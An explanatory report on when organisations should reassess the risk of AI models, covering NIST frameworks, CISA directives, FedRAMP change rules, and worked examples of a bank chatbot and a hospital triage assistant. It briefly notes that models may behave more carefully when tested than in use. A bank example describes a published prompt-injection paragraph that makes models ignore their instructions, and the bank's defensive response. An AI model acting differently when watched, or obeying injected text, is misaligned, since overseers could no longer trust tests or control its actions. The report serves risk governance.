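# Assessing the Risk of AI Models That Change: Scheduled Reviews, Capability Triggers and Continuous Monitoring

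## How cyber risk is assessed, and four ways AI models differ from other assets

A cyber risk assessment estimates what could go wrong with an organisation's computer systems, how likely that is, and how much harm would follow. Banks, hospitals and government departments make one before they put a system into use, then update it either at a fixed interval such as a year (a periodic assessment) or after an event such as a break-in or a major upgrade (a triggered assessment). Organisations developed this routine for servers, networks and office software. They now have to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) models too, which can change in ways a server does not. Security specialists, AI developers and lawmakers disagree about whether to respond with more frequent reviews, reviews that start when a model becomes more capable, continuous monitoring, or some mixture.

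Much of the public guidance on assessing cyber risk comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that writes security standards for federal bodies. Its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 sorts security work into six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover (Witte, 2026, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, NIST draft). Identify includes keeping track of assets. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) covers the assessment itself. The *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018) covers the longer cycle around it, from classifying a system to authorising it and monitoring it afterwards. Organisations outside the federal government may use all three voluntarily.

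### From inventory to review date

Suppose a US federal agency runs its own payroll server, a single machine that holds the salaries and bank details of 4,000 employees and sends a payment file to the bank every two weeks.

Assessment begins with the asset inventory, the organisation's list of the hardware, software, data and services it must protect. NIST's wording, reproduced in Cloudaware's *Asset Management (ID.AM)*, also includes facilities and people, and ties the effort spent on each asset to its importance. For the payroll server, the agency records the machine, its operating system, the payroll program and its version, the employee data, the link to the bank, and the name of the person responsible for it all. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal computing, requires federal agencies to list devices and software when they acquire them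 and to keep the list current (*Managing Information as a Strategic Resource*, 2016). The inventory also covers software that runs elsewhere. NIST's examples, reproduced in Cloudaware's *ID.AM-02*, include cloud applications and API services, meaning programs on a supplier's computers that answer requests over a network.

The assessor next identifies threats and vulnerabilities. NIST distinguishes the threat source (who or what causes the trouble) from the threat event (what happens). Sources include hostile attackers, human error, failing equipment or software, and outside disasters. A vulnerability is a weakness that a source could exploit. For the payroll server, an assessor might describe a criminal who sends a payroll clerk a fake login page and collects the password. Because the system does not ask for a second proof of identity, the criminal can then log in and redirect forty salaries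 to accounts abroad. NIST prefers whole scenarios to lists of single flaws because some flaws become reachable only after an attacker has used another. The assessor also notes standing conditions that raise or lower the odds of harm, such as the lack of an outside network connection, which makes a remote attack much harder.

To assess likelihood, an assessor estimates how probable it is that someone will attempt an attack within a stated period, such as the next year, and how probable it is that the attempt will cause harm. NIST's guide provides five-point scales for these estimates, as Rolling Thunder Security notes in a summary, but leaves open how to combine them. If the assessor rates the probability of an attempt "high" and the probability of harm "low", an agency that uses the larger value will record a high likelihood, while one that uses the smaller value will record a low likelihood.

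Impact is the size of the harm from lost secrecy (salaries leak), corrupted data (the wrong accounts get the money) or lost service (staff aren't paid on time). Risk is a function of likelihood and impact, and the organisation again chooses the rule for combining them. NIST cautions that assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement" and asks assessors to record their assumptions so that later readers can judge whether they still hold.

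The agency then picks controls, the safeguards that reduce the risk. Here they might be a second login factor, prompt patching, and a rule that a colleague confirms every change of bank details by phone. Somebody then tests whether the controls work. Dempsey, Ross and Stine (2014), in *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization*, give the federal cycle as six steps: categorise the system, select controls, implement them, assess them, authorise the system, and monitor it. At the authorisation step a senior manager, called the authorising official, reads the evidence and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is, the official explicitly accepts it on the agency's behalf, and the payroll server may run. NIST's 2018 edition added a preparation step before these six, which Berk (2020), in *NIST Ushers in a New Era of IT Risk Management*, links to a demand for top management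 to be more closely involved.

When Dempsey and colleagues wrote, most agencies' authorisation documents also carried a termination date. This is the strictest kind of review date, because the permission lapses and the agency has to examine the payroll server again.

### The three-year rule and its end

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued security controls for federal computers in 1978 and 1985, when these were central machines running custom-written programs. OMB's *Management of Federal Information Resources* (1996) rewrote the controls for networks and off-the-shelf software. It required agencies to reauthorise each system at least every three years, and to review its controls within the same period or sooner "when significant modifications are made to the system". The 1996 rule therefore combined a trigger with a schedule, and the scheduled review was there to catch changes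 the trigger missed. OMB also dropped its requirement for formal risk analyses, saying that agencies had spent heavily on them with little improvement in security.

Route Fifty's *Continuous monitoring* (2012) described agencies meeting the three-year reauthorisation requirement by hiring contractors to reproduce "voluminous documentation", at great cost and with little benefit to the systems. OMB had already begun to move away from this requirement. Lew (2011), in *FY 2011 Reporting Instructions for the Federal Information Security Management Act*, moved agencies from yearly to monthly reporting of key security figures. Nextgov's *New FISMA Regs Roll Back Three-Year Reauthorizations* (2011) quoted that year's official answers to agencies' questions, which stated that the three-year reauthorisation was no longer necessary because OMB now expected "ongoing authorizations". OMB repeated the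 instruction in a later memorandum, M-14-03.

Yet the three-year rule stayed in the circular until July 2016, so for almost five years an auditor could hold an agency to a requirement that OMB had told it to disregard. The 2016 text sets no fixed interval. Agencies reauthorise "on a time- or event-driven basis", according to how much risk they are willing to bear. Frank Reeder, who spent 22 years at OMB, had seen a lot of money spent on checklist security. He welcomed the change in Federal News Network's *Cyber checklist is dead, long-live the new A-130*, but was less sure that it would last. He argued that if auditors kept demanding every item in NIST's catalogue of controls, the catalogue would become another checklist.

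Under ongoing authorisation, the official reviews the payroll server's state at an agreed frequency. Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization*, a practical guide to the current rules, advises agencies to write that frequency into the authorisation in place of an end date. The official's information comes from continuous monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing signals about a system often enough to support current decisions. The official usually reauthorises the system in full only when an event raises the risk above what the organisation has agreed to tolerate.

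### Two assumptions

The reform changed the timetable. It left in place two assumptions on which the routine depends, whichever timetable an organisation uses.

One assumption is that the organisation knows what assets it has and what they do. The assessor can write a sensible scenario for the payroll server only because everyone agrees that it stores records, calculates pay and sends a file. Ongoing authorisation depends on the same knowledge, since Dempsey and colleagues admit a system to it only after a complete review of all its controls. Later monitoring starts from what that review found.

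The other assumption is that an asset stays much the same between reviews. NIST's guide qualifies this by calling the validity of any assessment "bounded in time". It gives the example of a safeguard whose assessment may be good only until the supplier's next release, and warns that new weaknesses appear as threats and surroundings change. But changes to a payroll server tend to be easy to recognise. The supplier publishes a new version, an administrator installs it, and a record shows the date. Between updates, the program keeps calculating overtime the same way. The changes in that period are mostly outside the server, such as criminals learning a new technique or a researcher finding a flaw that had been in the code for years.

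Neither assumption was quite true of ordinary software, since staff connect devices that nobody listed and cloud suppliers change their services overnight. Both held well enough for organisations to build a routine on them, but they are less reliable for AI models.

### Four properties of AI models

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that a training program adjusts, using many examples, until the outputs are close to what the model's makers want. Programmers write the training procedure, but they do not code the resulting abilities line by line, as they would code a rule for overtime pay. The organisation that trains a model is its developer, and the organisation that uses it in a product or service is its deployer, though one company can be both.

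On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in their letters, reports, websites and policy documents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI and exempts old rules, contracts and grants, so both names will remain in use for some time. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. The federal term covers any AI, including a program that sorts mail, whereas researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability.

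Now suppose the agency adds an assistant to its payroll service. Employees type questions about their payslips, and a language model answers them. The developer runs the model on its own computers, and the agency, as deployer, pays for access. The agency might record the assistant in its asset inventory as a single line under API services.

That line describes what the agency bought the model for, which may be a small part of what the model can do. Some abilities, called emergent capabilities, appear in larger or further-trained models even though nobody predicted them from smaller ones. A developer may discover such an ability only after release, or learn of it from a user. If the payslip assistant turns out to be good at finding flaws in software, the threat scenarios written for a question-answering tool are incomplete. The agency's inventory can list the correct model and still omit the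 ability that matters most for risk. How often abilities appear without warning is disputed.

The model can also change while its inventory entry stays the same. A silent update is a change to a model or its settings that the provider makes without clear notice to users. The provider might swap in a newer model under the old name, tighten or loosen a filter, or rewrite the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. An administrator has to install or allow a new version of the payroll server's software, which can prompt a new assessment, but nobody at the agency has to install an update to the assistant. A rule to reassess after a significant modification is therefore of little use to a deployer who does not know about the modification.

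The deployer makes other changes itself. The agency might fine-tune the model on several years of past payroll queries to make its answers sound less generic. Fine-tuning changes the numbers inside a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. The agency might then build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory or the ability to act in steps without changing those numbers. With a scaffold, the assistant could look up an employee's record, draft a correction and submit it. After either change, the agency is running something different from what the developer tested before release. The agency knows it has made a change, but it may not know whether the change is large enough to make the earlier assessment unreliable, or which of the two organisations should find out.

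An AI model may also behave differently in use than in tests, even when nobody has changed it. Assessors try a limited set of questions, while employees will ask things the assessors never thought of, in long conversations and with documents pasted in. Some models may also have evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that they are being tested, and might act more carefully under test than at work. The payroll server handles an auditor's login attempt exactly as it handles a thief's, so the authorising official can use a test of its login controls to help predict how they will work next month. A test of the assistant is a less reliable guide to its later behaviour. Testing more often does not solve this, because each repetition can have the same bias. The agency would need evidence from the assistant's ordinary work with employees.

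## The view that existing cyber practice can be adapted

AI models change quickly, but they may not need a new kind of assessment. Cloud software and attackers also change quickly, and security specialists have spent fifteen years building routines that do not wait for an annual review. On this view, people who contrast AI with cyber risk are comparing today's models with the cyber practice of the 1990s. An organisation that already monitors its systems, searches its network every week and sorts changes as they arrive has most of the procedures it needs, and should apply them to AI models before inventing new ones.

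### Checks at different speeds

The NIST guide *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-137; Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011) lets each organisation choose how often to check each control, rather than requiring uninterrupted testing. Controls are often checked more frequently if they change a lot, protect something critical or have known weaknesses. The agency with the payroll server might look for missing patches every day and inspect the lock on the server room once a year. If a provider replaces a model every few months, then by the same rule whatever depends on the model's answers needs frequent checks, but the lock still needs only a yearly inspection.

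Ongoing authorisation, which relies on this monitoring, took longer to spread. A November 2013 OMB memorandum gave agencies until 2017 to put continuous monitoring in place, according to FCW's *NIST updates monitoring authorization process* (2014). In an FAQ, NIST (2021) explained that the 2018 edition of its Risk Management Framework relies more heavily on monitoring than the previous edition and makes ongoing authorisation a separate task.

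The US government is still developing its approach to continuous cyber monitoring. *Testable Controls and Security Capabilities for Continuous Monitoring* (Takamura and Licata, 2025), a NIST draft, offers a method for identifying the controls that software can test automatically. In May 2026 OMB withdrew its 2021 rules on the activity records that agencies must keep. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reported that agencies must now submit plans built around continuous monitoring of events and the investigation of attacks.

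### Weekly searches and moving deadlines

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order federal civilian agencies to take security measures. Its Binding Operational Directive 23-01 (BOD 23-01) keeps scheduled checks but makes them much more frequent. Since 3 April 2023, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, agencies have had to search their networks automatically for connected devices every seven days and start scanning those devices for weaknesses every fourteen. Under the old rule, an agency could go about three years between reauthorisations. CISA connected the directive with the SolarWinds intrusions, in which attackers entered government networks through a trusted supplier's software updates.

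An agency must start each new scan on time even if the last one is still running, according to CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Improving Asset Visibility and Vulnerability Detection on Federal Networks*. The directive also includes a trigger, since CISA can request a new search at any time. Industrial Cyber's *CISA BOD 23-01 transforms FCEB agencies* gives the agency's time limit as 72 hours.

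CISA issued a newer directive, BOD 26-04, on 10 June 2026. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) lists two older patching directives that BOD 26-04 revokes. BOD 23-01 is not one of them, so its weekly and fortnightly intervals appear to remain in force. CISA (2026) said it issued the new directive partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems.

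Under BOD 26-04, an agency's deadline for fixing a flaw depends on whether the affected machine can be reached from the public internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers already exploit, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether success would give partial or total control. Deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, though the least urgent flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that the deadline can change when these facts change, for example if an agency takes a machine off the internet. CISA also recommends that agencies decide within two hours of a flaw entering the catalogue whether it needs the fastest treatment.

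### Notice in place of permission

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. It has long required reassessment when a service undergoes a significant change. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* uses NIST's definition, which is any change likely to make a real difference to a system's security or privacy. Providers used to ask the government's permission before making most such changes. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced a move to notification and described the old rule as one of the largest incentives for building separate government versions of cloud products. A rule meant to keep agencies safe could therefore leave them with older software. Requiring a regulator to approve each new version of an AI model would probably have some of the same effect.

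The detailed rules are in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026). A provider first decides what type of change it is making, and the type determines what it must tell its customers and when.

| Type of change | What the provider must do | AI example in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring, such as ordinary patching | No formal notice | None |
| Adaptive | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing | A further model joins an approved AI service, and no new service receives federal customer data |
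| Transformative | Give notice 30 and again 10 business days before starting, then within 5 business days of finishing and of completing the checks | A new AI feature uses customer data in a new way, for instance for training |
| Change of certification class | Undergo a new assessment | None |

Each notice must include the reason for the change and an analysis of its effect on the business or on security. The provider must also publish it in a machine-readable format, so a customer could load it directly into an asset inventory. FedRAMP launched these rules on 24 June 2026 and has let providers adopt them since 4 July. Certified providers must follow them from 1 January 2027, with a grace period until 1 June for those on the older certification track. Since 2 November, FedRAMP's public marketplace has also listed the outside services that each cloud product depends on (FedRAMP, 2026). A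 customer could look there to see whether a product uses a model supplied by another company.

### A customer-service model in a bank

A bank might run a chat assistant on its website using a model supplied by an outside developer. The assistant answers questions about fees and lost cards, and it can look up a customer's last ten transactions once they have logged in. CISA's directives and FedRAMP's rules do not bind a private bank, but the bank could copy them.

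The bank begins by listing the chat assistant in its inventory. It records the developer, the model's name and exact version number, the standing instructions, the filters, the look-up tool, the data that the tool can reach, and the employee responsible for the service. The instructions and filters have their own version numbers, so the entry changes if the marketing team rewrites the instructions, even when the model stays the same.

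In March the developer announces version 5 of the model and says it will withdraw version 4 in sixty days. The bank treats this as a significant change. Version 5 would read the same data through the same tool, so the change is adaptive under FedRAMP's categories. The bank reruns its tests anyway before it switches. It asks 400 customer questions with known answers and makes 50 attempts to obtain another customer's transactions, then compares the results with those for version 4 and files both sets. Changing the assistant's greeting would have been routine. Letting the assistant refund fees of up to $50 would be transformative, because a mistake or a trick could then cost the bank money. The bank would plan that change weeks ahead and reassess the whole service.

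In June a researcher publishes a new attack: a paragraph of text that, when pasted into the chat, makes models of this kind ignore their instructions. For the bank this is threat information, like news of a flaw in its web server, and most of the questions in BOD 26-04 still apply. The assistant is open to the public, anyone could automate the pasting, and a successful attacker would control what the assistant writes and how it uses its one tool. The question about CISA's catalogue applies less well, because the catalogue lists numbered flaws and an attack that works on many models may never receive a number. The bank decides to act within three days anyway. It switches off the transaction look-up that afternoon, searches stored conversations for the paragraph, and restores the look-up after a new filter has stopped the attack in tests.

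The bank's security staff would recognise all of these steps, none of which had to wait for an annual review. The repair is less familiar because a model has no faulty lines of code to replace, as a supplier would when fixing a web server. The bank's filter may therefore stop the published paragraph but let a reworded one through. The bank would do well to keep the attack, and several variations on it, among the tests it runs on every later version.

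### Who argues for adaptation

In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) argue in detail for applying cybersecurity methods to the most advanced AI models. They start from defence in depth, the principle that an organisation should never rely on a single safeguard. They illustrate it with a US bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. Three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb were out of action by the time it fell, and only the last prevented a detonation. They argue that the principle suits AI models because these are complex, fail in ways that are hard to predict, and could do serious harm if they fail.

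Ee and colleagues take three approaches from cybersecurity. In the functional approach, an organisation lists the kinds of safety work it needs, much as the Cybersecurity Framework does with its six functions, and checks that somebody is doing each. They would begin with this one because NIST's AI Risk Management Framework already supplies a list. At the bank, this check would quickly expose an assistant that nobody is assigned to monitor. But a long list of functions does little to help an organisation decide which to do first or see which threats the list misses.

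The lifecycle approach assigns safety work to each stage of a model's life, from design and training to use, and tries to move as much of it as possible to the early stages. It can miss work that belongs to no single stage, such as guarding against dishonest employees. The threat-based approach catalogues attackers' methods. The public catalogue MITRE ATLAS already covers attacks on AI systems, and Ee and colleagues want to extend it to attacks that people carry out using AI. This approach concerns only people who mean harm, so it would not cover an assistant that gives a customer the wrong deadline for disputing a charge.

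These methods can find gaps. When Ee and colleagues applied the functional and lifecycle approaches to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023, they found too little on reviews that would make a release depend on the results of a risk assessment, and on monitoring after release. They also pointed out that NIST's cyber catalogue had about 1,000 detailed controls, while AI had no equivalent. NIST has started to fill that gap. In December 2025 it released a draft profile on cybersecurity and AI for comment, and it has also been working to adapt its control catalogue to AI systems.

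The paper by Ee and colleagues is less helpful on timing than one might expect. They recommend that CISA re-evaluate the effects of advanced AI on the country's ten most vulnerable critical functions at least once every one to two years, but this schedule applies to a national review, not to a single product. A developer could release several models between reviews, so an agency that wanted to keep up would also need the faster routines of BOD 23-01 or FedRAMP. Ee and colleagues do not claim that any one framework is enough, and they ask developers to use all three approaches together.

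Federal agencies have mostly chosen to extend their existing cyber practice. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) builds explicitly on the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, lists updating the agency's cyber incident guidance among the next tasks.

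The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks and would supervise the bank in the example, takes a similar view. In late 2026 it told its examiners to consider how AI adds to the risks that banks already manage, such as operational and credit risk, rather than treat it as a separate risk category. The OCC also puts more weight on the consequences of a failure, and on how much a system may do without a person, than on how advanced the technology is. By that reasoning, the system's power to refund $50 deserves more of the bank's attention than the step from version 4 to version 5.

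### What a version number leaves out

Critics of adaptation can accept nearly everything above about speed. Their main objection is that an inventory records which component is present but not what it can do, which is the gap in the payslip assistant's entry. Version 5 of the bank's model might be able to break into a poorly protected website where version 4 could not, and the inventory would show only the new version number. Ee and colleagues themselves warn that developers may not foresee dangerous abilities of this kind.

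The federal rules have the same gap. CISA's guidance limits BOD 23-01 to finding devices with a network address and scanning them for weaknesses. It excludes software management, as well as software that a third party runs and manages as a service. A weekly search would therefore find a server on which an agency hosts its own model but would not identify the model, and it could entirely miss an assistant that runs on a supplier's computers.

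FedRAMP covers such services, but in its AI examples the type of change depends on where customer data goes. A provider that adds a much more capable model to an approved service can call the change adaptive as long as no new service receives the data. Its customers might then use the model for two weeks before being notified. A careful provider could decide that the new model changes the service's risk profile, which is one of FedRAMP's tests for a transformative change, and give six weeks' notice, but the examples do not encourage this.

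Defenders of adaptation can reasonably reply that an inventory could record capability as one more attribute of the asset. Inventories already hold judgements that no scan could produce, such as how sensitive a server's data is. The bank could add a field for the model's skill at exploiting website flaws and enter "3 of 40 test tasks, version 4, no tools, January". If version 5 completes 22 of the 40, the bank would update the entry, and it can treat a change of that size as a reason to reassess. BOD 26-04 already works roughly this way, since a change in a machine's recorded exposure can change the deadline for fixing it.

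But the extra field is only as reliable as the measurement behind it. It can cover only abilities that somebody has thought of and built a test for. The score must also be close to the most that the model can do, and 3 out of 40 after a day's testing may be a poor guide to what a patient attacker could get from the same model. The score also applies only to the set-up that was tested. Once the bank connects the refund tool or fine-tunes the model on old conversations, the January figure no longer describes the system in use.

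Most banks could not run such a test themselves. They would depend on the developer to publish comparable results for every version and to tell them when the version changes. If the developer updates the model without telling them, their inventories will list an outdated version number and score.

A deployer can partly protect itself against abilities missing from its records by restricting what the model can reach. If the bank connects version 5 only to the look-up tool, the model has little opportunity to attack the payment system, however skilled it is at breaking into computers. The developer cannot rely on the bank's restrictions, because it sells the same model to thousands of other customers, who will connect it to whatever they choose. The developer therefore needs an accurate record of what the model can do much more than the bank does.

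## Repeated assessment in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and Generative AI Profile

A record of what a model can do must be rechecked to stay accurate. NIST's AI guidance, which is separate from its cyber guides, treats repeated checking as a general principle. A 2020 law directed NIST to write the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework is voluntary, and NIST intended it for organisations of every size and sector, whether they build AI systems or buy them.

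NIST says an organisation should manage the risks of an AI system from its design until it goes out of use, and should repeat the work as circumstances change. It leaves each organisation to decide when to reassess. It sets no fixed interval, such as the three years that once applied to federal computer systems, and does not list events that must start a new assessment.

### Four functions, used more than once

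NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Suppose a hospital wants to use a language model as an assistant that drafts replies to messages patients send through its website and flags the urgent messages. A nurse will read every draft before it is sent. Under Govern, the hospital decides who is accountable for the assistant and how much risk it will accept. Under Map, it records what the assistant is for, what it can do, who could be harmed if it goes wrong, and which parts come from suppliers. Under Measure, it tests the assistant and monitors it in use. Under Manage, it decides whether to go ahead and which risks to address first.

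The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, and each subcategory briefly describes a result the organisation should reach. The Map 3 category includes an understanding of the system's capabilities, which was missing from the bank's inventory entry. NIST also expects users to keep applying Map as "context, capabilities, risks, benefits, and potential impacts evolve over time". A rise in capability is therefore a reason to return to Map, although NIST does not define how large the rise must be.

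The hospital uses its list of risks from Map to choose what to test, starting with the most serious. It uses the test results to decide, under Manage, whether the assistant should go into service. If nurses using the assistant then report that it misreads Spanish messages, the hospital has found a risk that was not on its list. It adds the risk under Map, writes Spanish test messages under Measure, and decides under Manage whether nurses should answer Spanish messages themselves in the meantime. If nobody had the job of reading the nurses' complaints, the hospital also has to fix that under Govern. NIST calls the process iterative. It expects most users to start with Map once Govern is in place, but allows any order.

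An organisation may go through Map, Measure and Manage at every stage of a system's life. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a supplement on generative AI, lists these stages as design, development, deployment, operation and decommissioning. NIST explains that early and later measurements may differ because some risks are latent at first and grow as a system changes. It also warns that laboratory results may not match the risks that appear in real use.

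### The subcategories behind the repetition

Nine subcategories contribute most to making assessment repeated rather than one-off. NIST describes what an organisation should do under each, but leaves the organisation at least one decision about timing, thresholds or responsibility.

| Subcategory | What the organisation should do | What it must decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.5 | Plan ongoing monitoring and periodic review of its risk management process and the outcomes, and define who does what | How often to review |
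| Govern 1.6 | Have a way to inventory its AI systems, with resources that match its risk priorities | What an entry contains and when to update it |
| Measure 1.2 | Regularly assess whether its metrics are appropriate and its controls effective, and update them | How often, and when a metric is no longer fit for use |
| Measure 2.4 | Monitor how the system and its components work and behave in production | Which signals to watch, and how large a change calls for action |
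| Measure 3.1 | Have methods, staff and records for regularly identifying and tracking existing, unanticipated and emergent risks | How often, and which staff |
| Measure 3.2 | Consider ways to track risks that are hard to assess with current techniques or that have no metric yet | What to do about a risk it cannot measure |
| Manage 2.3 | Follow procedures to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk once someone identifies it | Who looks for such risks, and how fast to respond |
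| Manage 2.4 | Be able to replace, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes do not fit its intended use, with responsibilities assigned | How poor the fit must be, and who gives the order |
| Manage 4.1 | Carry out a monitoring plan after deployment that covers user feedback, appeals, incidents, recovery, decommissioning and change management | Which changes matter, and by what deadline to deal with them |

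Govern 1.5 is the part of the framework closest to a schedule. It covers the organisation's risk management process and its outcomes, so a hospital could review its committee's work every January without retesting any models. Other provisions cover regular testing, such as Measure 2.6 on safety risks.

Measure 1.2 deals with a problem the payroll server hardly had: a test can become less useful even while the system passes it. If a new model answers every question in the hospital's test correctly, the hospital can no longer use that test to tell a good model from a very good one or to notice a small decline, so someone has to check the tests as well as the model.

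In Measure 3.1, "emergent" describes risks, not capabilities. A new risk might come from an emergent capability, but it might equally come from nurses who start pasting laboratory results into an assistant meant for appointment questions. Measure 3.2 is weaker than the others in the table because an organisation can satisfy its wording by considering how to track a hard-to-measure risk, even if it then decides not to track it.

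Manage 2.3 and Manage 2.4 both start from an event, but the event triggers a response rather than a new assessment. A hospital that switches off its assistant after a dangerous draft has done what Manage 2.4 describes, even if it never investigates what else the model gets wrong. The hospital must decide for itself to follow the response with a new assessment.

### What the Generative AI Profile adds

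The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), a supplement published in July 2024, applies the framework to models that produce text, images, sound or video. It describes twelve risks, including confident false statements, easier cyberattacks and supplier components that nobody has checked properly. It also suggests actions under many of the framework's subcategories and gives each action an identifier. For example, MG-3.1-003 is the third action suggested for Manage 3.1.

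Several actions tie reassessment to an event. MG-3.1-003 is to "re-assess model risks after fine-tuning or retrieval-augmented generation implementation". In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The action also applies when an organisation uses a supplier's model for something that initial testing did not cover. The hospital would reassess if it fine-tuned the model on old replies from nurses, connected it to the hospital's leaflets, or began using it for discharge letters. NIST sets no deadline for this action and does not specify how much of the original assessment to repeat.

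Under MP-4.1-008, organisations should re-evaluate risks when they adapt a model to a new domain. They should also set up warning systems to detect when people are using it in a new domain, where earlier assumptions "may no longer hold". This monitoring can lead to an assessment, but only for a change in use. For changes in the model's abilities, NIST relies mainly on repeated tests. GV-1.3-003 suggests that developers of highly capable models plan, before development starts, to test at intervals of their choosing for abilities related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

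The advice on fine-tuning is uneven. MS-2.7-008 is clear: "Verify fine-tuning does not compromise safety and security controls." Under MS-2.6-003, an organisation re-evaluates a fine-tuned model's safety features when the risk exceeds its risk tolerance, which is close to circular because it would usually need to evaluate the model to find out how large the risk is.

NIST also has suggestions for organisations that depend on a supplier. GV-1.6-003 adds the underlying model and its version to the inventory entry, along with known problems from public incident databases. GV-6.2-004 calls for policies on continuous monitoring of suppliers' systems in use. MS-2.5-006 covers regular reviews of safety measures, especially when a system operates in new circumstances, and includes re-examining why the organisation first judged the system safe. A reviewer might find that the judgement relied on an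 assumption that is no longer true, such as that the model could not read images.

The Profile lists no actions under Measure 1.2, 2.4 or 3.1, where the framework depends most on monitoring systems in use. NIST limited the work behind the Profile to governance, the origins of digital content, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents, and said it might add other subcategories later. MG-4.1-002, which covers processes for monitoring after deployment, fills part of the gap, and NIST later wrote about monitoring in AI 800-4. The Profile also leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That limit was defensible for guidance based on evidence, but a developer whose next model is far more capable cannot expect to find that model's risks already listed.

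### A supplier replaces the model

The hospital's assistant has been in service for eight months. Before launch, the hospital tested it on 500 old messages, 60 of them urgent, and it failed to mark two of the urgent ones. The hospital had decided to accept a miss rate of up to 5%, or three in 60. In September the supplier writes that it will replace the model behind the service with a newer one in thirty days.

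The hospital knows about the replacement only because its contract requires notice. In GV-6.2-007, NIST suggests that contracts specify who is responsible for changes to a system over time, but the notices it suggests requesting are about serious incidents. A hospital that copied this suggestion into its contract might be told about a data leak but not about a new model.

After an administrator updates the model's version in the inventory, the hospital has to decide whether to reassess. It has not fine-tuned anything, added documents or found a new use, so on a strict reading MG-3.1-003 does not apply. A more cautious reader would reassess because nobody has tested the new model for this use. Manage 4.1 covers change management but does not define which changes are large enough to matter. The hospital decides to treat every model replacement as a material change, meaning one large enough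 that it can no longer rely on the earlier assessment.

The hospital returns to the Map function first. It reads the developer's published descriptions of the new model, as MG-3.1-005 suggests, and learns that the model can interpret photographs. Patients will soon attach pictures of rashes and pill boxes, which the old assistant ignored. The hospital has no risk scenario for this and no dermatologist free to write one, so it blocks images for now. It would like to know whether the supplier has tested the model on medical pictures, but NIST warns that a developer may not be open about how it measured risk. NIST also holds that everyone involved shares responsibility for a trustworthy system, which does not settle whether the hospital or the supplier should run this test.

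Under Measure, the hospital repeats its test, and the new model misses five of the 60 urgent messages. With so few messages, a rise from two to five could easily be chance. NIST recommends reporting the uncertainty of test results but does not set a sample size. The hospital collects 300 more urgent messages and runs both models on them. The old model misses 11 and the new one misses 24. The new model's 8% miss rate is above the limit, and the difference between the models is unlikely to be chance.

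The hospital's correction rate is also hard to interpret. Nurses used to correct about 30% of the drafts, and in a week's trial of the new model they correct 12%. The drafts may be better, or they may read so smoothly that tired nurses have stopped checking them. Measure 1.2 covers this kind of question. To get a more useful figure, the hospital puts deliberate mistakes into 50 practice drafts and counts how many the nurses catch.

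Under Manage, the hospital has to decide whether to proceed, and it cannot keep the old model. It could have nurses write every reply, a fallback that GV-6.2-006 allows for. Instead it adds a rule that sends any message mentioning chest pain, heavy bleeding or a few dozen other warning signs straight to a nurse. The combined system misses 9 of the 300 urgent messages, or 3%, and the medical director approves it. The hospital set the 5% limit itself, because NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. Another hospital could have approved the new model at 8% and still followed the framework.

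Three weeks after the switch, a nurse stops a draft that advises a patient to stop taking a blood thinner before a dental appointment. None of the 500 test messages had asked about stopping a medicine. The hospital now has a previously unknown risk under Manage 2.3, and it must decide under Manage 2.4 whether to switch the assistant off. MG-2.4-004 suggests setting specific criteria for this decision in advance and reviewing them regularly. Under its criteria, the hospital shuts down any part of the service that produces a draft that could have caused serious injury, so that afternoon it stops the assistant from answering questions about medicines.

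MG-4.3-001 suggests an assessment after each incident to check that the response worked. The hospital uses this assessment to update its work under the other functions. It adds advice on stopping medicines to its list of risks and writes 40 test messages on the subject. Under Govern, it decides that replacing the model or having a near miss will trigger a new assessment, in addition to the annual review.

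Other hospitals that use the same service may be getting the same advice about blood thinners. Manage 4.3 provides for telling "relevant AI actors" about incidents, but it does not specify who should warn the supplier's other customers. In November 2026, NIST still listed responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as something to clarify in its work on incidents.

### Why NIST left the timing open, and an early objection

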